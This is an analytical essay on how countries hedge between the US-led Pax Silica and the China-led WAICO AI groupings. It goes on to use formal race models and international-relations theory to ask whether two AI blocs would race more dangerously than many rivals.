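The United States and China offer Kazakhstan different things. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists investment, technology transfer and access to partners' markets, and says the country wants to be more than a supplier of raw materials. The government has signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley". Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025, according to local officials, and WAICO offers it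 a voice in setting standards.

Kazakhstan also has something to bargain with. According to The Times of Central Asia, it mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American reactor operators received. It also plans to build a gallium plant, which would interest Washington because China has used gallium exports as leverage. Kazakhstan has promised Beijing little so far. Its published summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no duty to share data or computing power, or to buy Chinese products.

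The letter's leak did not visibly change Kazakhstan's behaviour. Four days later, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). They had presumably begun preparing the agreement before the leak, so it is better evidence of steady cooperation than of defiance. In late November, The Standard still described Kazakhstan as a member of both groupings.

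So a state can keep both memberships when it sells something Washington needs and its work with China is not very sensitive. But Washington hasn't yet tried to punish Kazakhstan, so we don't know what the country would do if the Nvidia deal were at risk. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told The Korea Times that Kazakhstan is in a "very precarious spot".

Neighbouring Uzbekistan belongs only to WAICO but also wants American technology. Ten days after the leak, presidential aide Bobur Khodjaev told a forum in Tashkent that American companies offered the most advanced chips and models, that China offered much cheaper open ones, and that "we would like to have access to both."

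### Indonesia and Singapore

Indonesia took a similar line after helping to found WAICO. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said the country should be able to belong to both groupings "and choose the best system". Beijing therefore cannot treat Indonesia's signature as a promise to exclude the United States. Five members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) were among WAICO's founders. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes the different choices within ASEAN to differing needs and partnerships rather than to a clear regional split.

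Singapore was a founding signatory of the US-led Pax Silica, and on 9 September 2026 its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, told Parliament that it was considering an invitation to join WAICO. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*, she said the decision would depend on WAICO's objectives, the areas of common interest and how membership would fit with Singapore's other commitments. She saw little point in comparing the two initiatives one to one.

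Teo told Parliament that it was still hard to know which standards bodies would matter most, and that most companies in Singapore also operate abroad, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. If American and Chinese standards diverged, those companies might have to build everything twice. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore thinks membership could give Singapore more say over the rules if WAICO turns out to be substantial and independent. Analysts quoted by the Taiwanese outlet SUN Media warn that Washington might retaliate with technology restrictions.

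Two months after Teo's answer, Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. Days later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong met Chinese leaders and discussed practical cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Singapore seems to be putting its access to American chips first and keeping as much of its relationship with China as that allows. WAICO's membership had not grown between August and 9 November, when China last gave a count, so the invitation was apparently still open. Washington may have influenced the delay, but Singapore would probably have waited anyway to see whether a new organisation does anything.

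Singapore has gained only partial privileges from siding with Washington, since the November chip rule puts it under the same licence requirements as Indonesia. A government choosing between the two groups could reasonably conclude that joining the American one would not guarantee it chips.

### The Gulf and Australia

Saudi Arabia hedges by combining American chips with a Chinese model. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, has a deal with Nvidia to expand its computing power, and in September it unveiled a platform built on a Chinese company's open model. It did not have to join a Chinese-led bloc to use the model. Humain depends more on the chips than on the model. It could keep running the current model or switch to another if China withheld the next one, but it could not expand as planned if Washington withheld chips. Washington could use that dependence to demand that American chips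 run only approved models. The choice of model, now the easiest place to hedge, would then become a hard one.

The United Arab Emirates has already had to make such a choice. American officials worried about the Chinese links of G42, the country's leading AI company. In late 2023, G42's chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April. In January 2026, the Emirates became the ninth signatory of Pax Silica, by the Hudson Institute's count. That month, Helberg said Gulf partners would have to meet "very specific, pretty strict standards", according to a news report that MEXC reposted as *US will ‘trust but verify’ in Pax Silica AI coalition* (2026).

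The Emirati case is the best evidence that pressure works. Washington had something the Emirates badly wanted, asked for a specific change and could see whether it happened. But the Emirates changed sides only in the layer Washington cared about most. In January 2024, a month after G42's announcement, they joined BRICS, which includes China and is one of the groupings to which Xi has promised an AI centre.

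Australia is a weaker example of hedging. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese agreed with Chinese leaders to hold a dialogue on AI safety and governance, according to an editorial in The Standard. Australia is an American ally, and talking about safety doesn't make it dependent on Chinese technology. The United States has also agreed to an AI dialogue with China, so it could hardly object. Australia's example suggests that countries could join an allied consortium and still talk to China, which might make the consortium look less like a hostile bloc.

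Even close US allies want some Chinese technology. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, told The Korea Times that Japan will not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". Japan would almost certainly be in any consortium, so the members would have to agree on which applications count as lower-risk.

### What happens when Washington pushes

Pressure on these states to choose a side could harden the two groupings into blocs. WAICO already had its 38 signatories by 19 August, according to ChinaTechNews, so the leak may have deterred other states from signing later. None of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration has joined WAICO, though most were never likely to.

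It could also push states towards Beijing, as China hopes. The Chinese embassy in Washington said such actions would "only stifle global AI advances", according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Kyle Chan thinks Beijing sounds more welcoming because it still needs to court third countries, while Washington already has a network of allies. China has also paid for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to the research lab AidData. The Korea Times names seven of the largest recipients, and only four of them (Zambia, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya) were among WAICO's first 37 signatories, so Beijing evidently doesn't require recipients to join.

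There is one sign that Beijing might become less relaxed. The Straits Times cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese officials lobbied ASEAN countries before WAICO's founding and offered them "exclusive privileges" for their support. Nobody has said what these were. An extra benefit for members is much less restrictive than a demand that they stop buying American chips, and no such demand is known.

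No country in these cases has moved towards China because of the letter. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan carried on as before, which fits a third possibility, that pressure fails because the threat isn't believable. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan, it would lose a partner in uranium and other minerals and help Beijing portray the United States as a bully. The Emirates gave way when the demand was narrow and the reward was large, whereas Kazakhstan received a general instruction to pick sides, with no new reward for doing so.

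The cases suggest that China would struggle to find members for a real bloc. Governments want Chinese technology because it is cheap and makes them less dependent on the United States, and they would lose both advantages if they had to give up American technology to get it. If Washington forced them to choose today, the states with the most to offer would probably side with it reluctantly, leaving China with partners already under sanctions.

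An AGI consortium could strengthen that pull, but only for states that expected to share in its AI. In the table, American access rises to 30 because the country making the choice can use the consortium's AI. Japan or Australia could expect such access. Indonesia and Kazakhstan would be unlikely to become founders, and if the consortium kept its best systems for members, American access might be worth no more to them than it is now. They would keep hedging, and would also worry that a few governments controlled AI systems they could not buy from anyone.

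## Whether two blocs would race more dangerously than many rivals

Suppose an allied consortium did divide AI development between two blocs, even though so many states want to deal with both sides. Whether that would be worse than a race among many rivals depends on the danger in question:

- Development could speed up, leaving less time to prepare for AGI.
- Developers could spend less on safety, making a disaster more likely.
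- One side could attack the other.

One of these dangers can increase while another decreases. A consortium that pooled its members' chips might reach AGI sooner, but with enough of a lead to test it properly. Two hostile blocs might avoid war for decades, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, while building weapons as fast as they could.

### How a race erodes safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled only the danger to safety. Their race works like this:

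1. Each of n teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and µ, drawn at random.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI. A weaker team can therefore win by being more reckless.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. The number e is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

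The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 1, a team can make up even the largest possible gap in skill by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 5, it can make up only a fifth of that gap.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others pick. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. Its own AI also becomes riskier by the same amount as the reduction, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, so every team settles on s = µ/(en).

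A team that knows only its own capability, x, skimps on safety if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To win, the second team would have to set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Once the leader's level is down to Δ/e, the second team would rather lose than do that.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, low µ | Chance of disaster, higher µ |
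|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Only its own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)µ^n) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n) |

With µ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster for five rivals and for two blocs:

| What each team knows | Five rivals, e = 0.3 | Five rivals, e = 0.5 | Two blocs, e = 0.5 | Two blocs, e = 1 |
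|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 33% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 62% | 72% | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 51% | 67% | 42% | 67% |

If five rivals merge into two blocs and enmity stays at 0.5, the race becomes safer in every row. If the merger also doubles enmity to 1, much of that benefit disappears, or almost all of it when everyone's capability is public. If the five rivals start on fairly good terms (0.3), merging into two hostile blocs makes the race more dangerous in every row. The percentages aren't forecasts, but they show that added enmity can cancel the safety gained from having fewer racers.

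In this model, less enmity always makes the race safer. Having fewer teams usually does too, except that extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With the importance of skill (µ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

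The race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. This is odd, because diplomats usually want rivals to know more about each other. At maximum enmity, letting teams know everyone's capability is generally no safer than letting them know only their own. It can be safer when both enmity and µ are low, as in the table's two columns with enmity at 0.5.

The model draws capabilities at random, so a merged bloc is no stronger in it than a single laboratory, but allies who pooled their chips would probably extend their lead. When capabilities are public, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If forming blocs raises enmity to 1, the leader needs a lead of 0.6 to stay as careful. A consortium would therefore have to increase its lead by at least the same proportion as it increased enmity. Abraham and colleagues also object that the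 model does not explain why the teams invest in the race at all.

### What later models add

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study races between states to build a powerful military technology that might cause a disaster for everyone. They add a measure of how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

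They also find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close. On balance, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Inspections between two blocs might therefore calm a slow contest over AI in the economy but worsen a contest for a decisive weapon, which is what people who expect a consortium to provoke China usually have in mind.

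A state can also sacrifice safety needlessly to beat a rival that isn't close. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the wartime race for the atomic bomb. American and British scientists feared that Germany was ahead, but by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that it was far behind.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state will use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state waits unless it catches up. It may not wait if it is capable and the rivals are very hostile. China's laboratories are capable and only months behind, so whether China waits may depend mainly on how hostile the rivals are.

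Two rivals may also be able to make a deal without anyone to enforce it. In Stafford and Trager (2022), *The IAEA Solution*, the trailing side gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Forethought's offer to countries that stop training frontier models is similar. But when being first is very valuable, the deal prevents a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. Presumably a state just behind still hopes to win, while a leader far ahead has little reason to share.

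### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Abraham and colleagues give the exact condition under which two countries are stuck in a race. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra risk. Each country then accelerates whatever the other does if

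(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the left side is smaller than c, mutual restraint is also stable, so the countries can avoid the race if they trust each other.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.35 and c is 12. The left side is 0.15 × 60 = 9, which is less than c, so restraint is possible. Now suppose the division into blocs lowers B to 10, because the winner would share less with an enemy. The left side becomes 0.15 × 90 = 13.5, which is more than c, so both sides race, even though AGI is no easier to build and no less risky.

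The RAND game also has a version that lasts many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each one. Both countries earn something from ordinary AI while they wait. Suppose each commits to one course until AGI arrives, and p is the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round. Restraint is stable if it earns more per round than accelerating alone does, by at least

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c).

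In the example with blocs, the last bracket is 1.5. If p is 0.9, restraint needs to yield only 0.17 more per round, but if p is 0.5, it needs to yield 1.5 more. Two blocs would therefore find an agreement harder to keep as AGI came closer and p fell.

Countries can also agree to hold back and punish any cheater by accelerating permanently, but the threat works only if they can detect cheating. Detection should be easier with one rival to watch than with four. Abraham and colleagues model only two players and leave larger games to future work, so their model explains how two blocs might get trapped in a race but cannot show whether five rivals would do better. They also assume that two accelerating countries create no more risk than one.

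### The older dispute about two powers and many

Political scientists were debating a similar question in 1964, when Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with many. With only two, each watches the other everywhere, so neither can gain much unnoticed. Frequent crises worried Waltz less than they worried others because he thought they took the place of wars. Each of the two powers is also so much stronger than its allies that it can lose one without disaster, as both the United States and the Soviet Union did with China.

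Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer took the opposite view in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. Two powers have one relationship between them, while five have ten, and a government that quarrels with another over one issue may need its help on the next. Each of five equal powers can also give any one rival only about a quarter of its attention, so a quarrel is less likely to escalate. Arms races slow down too, because each power can assume that some of a rival's new weapons are meant for others, whereas with only two powers each assumes they are all meant for it.

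Some of these premises carry over to AI much better than others:

| Premise | Who relied on it | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Each power can follow what its rival is doing | Waltz | Partly. Data centres are visible, but the abilities of a model are hard to measure |
| The two powers can afford to lose allies | Waltz | Not the United States, which needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips |
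| Governments have time to settle a crisis | Waltz | Less so, if AI speeds up attacks and decisions |
| Rivals need one another on other issues | Deutsch and Singer | Yes, for now. Blocs would weaken these ties |
| A rival divides its weapons among several enemies | Deutsch and Singer | No. The same AGI could threaten everyone at once |
| Attention is scarce | Deutsch and Singer | Only weakly, since every laboratory watches the leader |

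The second row counts against the first theory because the United States could not treat the loss of an ally that makes its chips or chipmaking machines as minor, so it might have to back that ally in a dispute with China. The fifth row counts against the second theory because, if one company built a decisive AGI, its rivals would be no safer for being numerous.

Neither theory fits a consortium exactly. Waltz was writing about two dominant states, not two groups of states. In Europe before 1914, the great powers belonged to opposing alliances, which helped turn a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a general war. A consortium of nine governments could likewise turn one member's quarrel into a wider conflict.

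Waltz also defined stability narrowly, as the system lasting without a major war. By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union held nearly all of the world's roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads, but they had never fought each other directly. Waltz could therefore be right about war between two AI blocs even if both raced and neglected safety.

### How many racers a consortium would remove

The rivals in AI today are mostly companies. Nearly all the leading laboratories are in the United States and China. Laboratories in allied countries are mostly smaller or, like Google DeepMind in London, belong to American companies. Merging the allies' laboratories would therefore remove few competitors unless OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other leading American companies merged too.

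Aschenbrenner's government project might reduce the number of competing teams. Forethought's project could limit competition by requiring its approval for the largest training runs. Amodei's original entente would have left the companies competing with one another while raising the stakes of the contest with China. In the race model, increasing enmity without changing the number of teams always makes the race more dangerous.

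A merged project might also be faster. If five companies each have a fifth of the chips, a merger could put all of them into one training run and end a lot of duplicated work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that faster development gives safety researchers less time to study the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. The merged project's leaders could choose to go slower, since they would no longer have to beat American competitors to market, but only if they felt safe from China.

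Like Katzke and Futerman, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing isn't in any country's interest. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then change three of them:

| Outcome for one country | Supporters' view | Revised view | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 | Cooperation reduces risks and brings other benefits |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | The lead may be too small for domination, or rivals may steal the model |
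| Both race | 2 | 1 | Racing makes several kinds of catastrophe likelier |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 | None |

The revised payoffs turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order is meant to matter.

If we take the numbers literally, though, two parties might bargain more easily than five. With one rival, restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 33% likely to hold back. With four rivals, any one of whom could spoil the deal, the chance that all four hold back must exceed 33%. If they decide independently, each must be at least 76% likely to hold back, because 0.76 to the fourth power is about 0.33.

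*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that when developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were presumably far from the frontier, but the more groups reach it, the more likely it is that one of them will be reckless.

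Two blocs gain these advantages only if each can control its own developers. If the American side made a deal with China but couldn't make its companies comply, the deal would still depend on every one of them. China's government could probably restrain Chinese companies more easily, though it would have to monitor them closely.

A consortium could also add a competitor to the race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no AGI race was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", although its companies are competing hard. Both papers warn that an American race could persuade Beijing to start one. A consortium might therefore merge several American companies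 but bring in the Chinese state as a new competitor with far more money than any of them.

### The danger of war

The three risks in the Rendall paper's title are being overtaken, causing a war and losing control of AI. The paper argues that AI could lead to war by making the balance of power harder to judge. Governments can count planes and missiles, but their estimates of what an AI can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two sides could both go to war expecting to win.

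This makes Waltz's two-power world less stable, but it may destabilize a world of many powers even more. In a group of five, each power has to judge four rivals and guess who would side with whom. Cyberattacks are also harder to attribute when more countries could have carried them out.

But when there are only two blocs, each has more to fear from the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, besides tempting a government to attack before its rival gets AGI:

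- Fast, cheap autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, or could knock out the systems that control nuclear forces.
- AI could help find submarines and mobile missiles, making a disarming first strike seem possible.
- Military staffs that relied on AI could leave leaders less time to correct a mistake or call the other side.

They think a race makes all three worse because it uses up the time governments need to negotiate safeguards. Fearon's doubts about whether AGI could really disarm a nuclear power still apply, but Rendall and colleagues note that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis.

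They are less sure that a government would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. Either might do so if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, much as Washington risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A consortium would somewhat raise the risk of a preventive war, because Beijing would find AGI harder to dismiss once nine governments were paying for it.

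Threats of sabotage might slow both blocs down, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this would last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without enormous data centres, which are the easiest targets. Well-guarded projects could also become so hard to sabotage that missile strikes would be the only threat left. A consortium with sites in several countries would be better protected, so it could reach that point sooner.

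### Which assumptions decide the answer

| Question | Two blocs are safer if | Two blocs are more dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| Who is racing? | Each bloc merges or controls its laboratories | Companies keep competing inside the blocs |
| How hostile are they? | Hostility stays about the same | Hostility grows faster than the leader's margin |
| What happens to the loser? | It keeps its security and a share of the benefits | It expects domination |
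| Would China race anyway? | Yes, the state is already committed | No, the consortium persuades it to start |
| What do inspections reveal? | A wide gap, or a contest that small leads don't decide | A close race for a decisive advantage |
| Can each side still retaliate after an attack? | Yes, and both know it | One of them doubts it |

The first two questions probably matter most for safety spending, and their answers point to different kinds of consortium. A joint project that stopped its members' companies from racing and made China a credible offer could be less dangerous than today's competition. A looser coalition that cut China off from chips but left OpenAI, Google and Anthropic competing would increase hostility without reducing the number of competitors. The looser coalition would be much easier for governments to set up, since it wouldn't require merging American companies or giving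 up national control.

The risk of war depends more on whether each bloc could still retaliate than on the number of blocs. Two blocs that both kept that ability might be as stable as Waltz expected, but if one feared losing it, having fewer rivals to watch would do little to reassure that bloc.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that rivals share what they learn about making AI safe, which would help whether there are two blocs or many competitors. Each country has reason to do so because none wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Two AI blocs could share safety research in the same way, but only if their secrecy rules allowed it.
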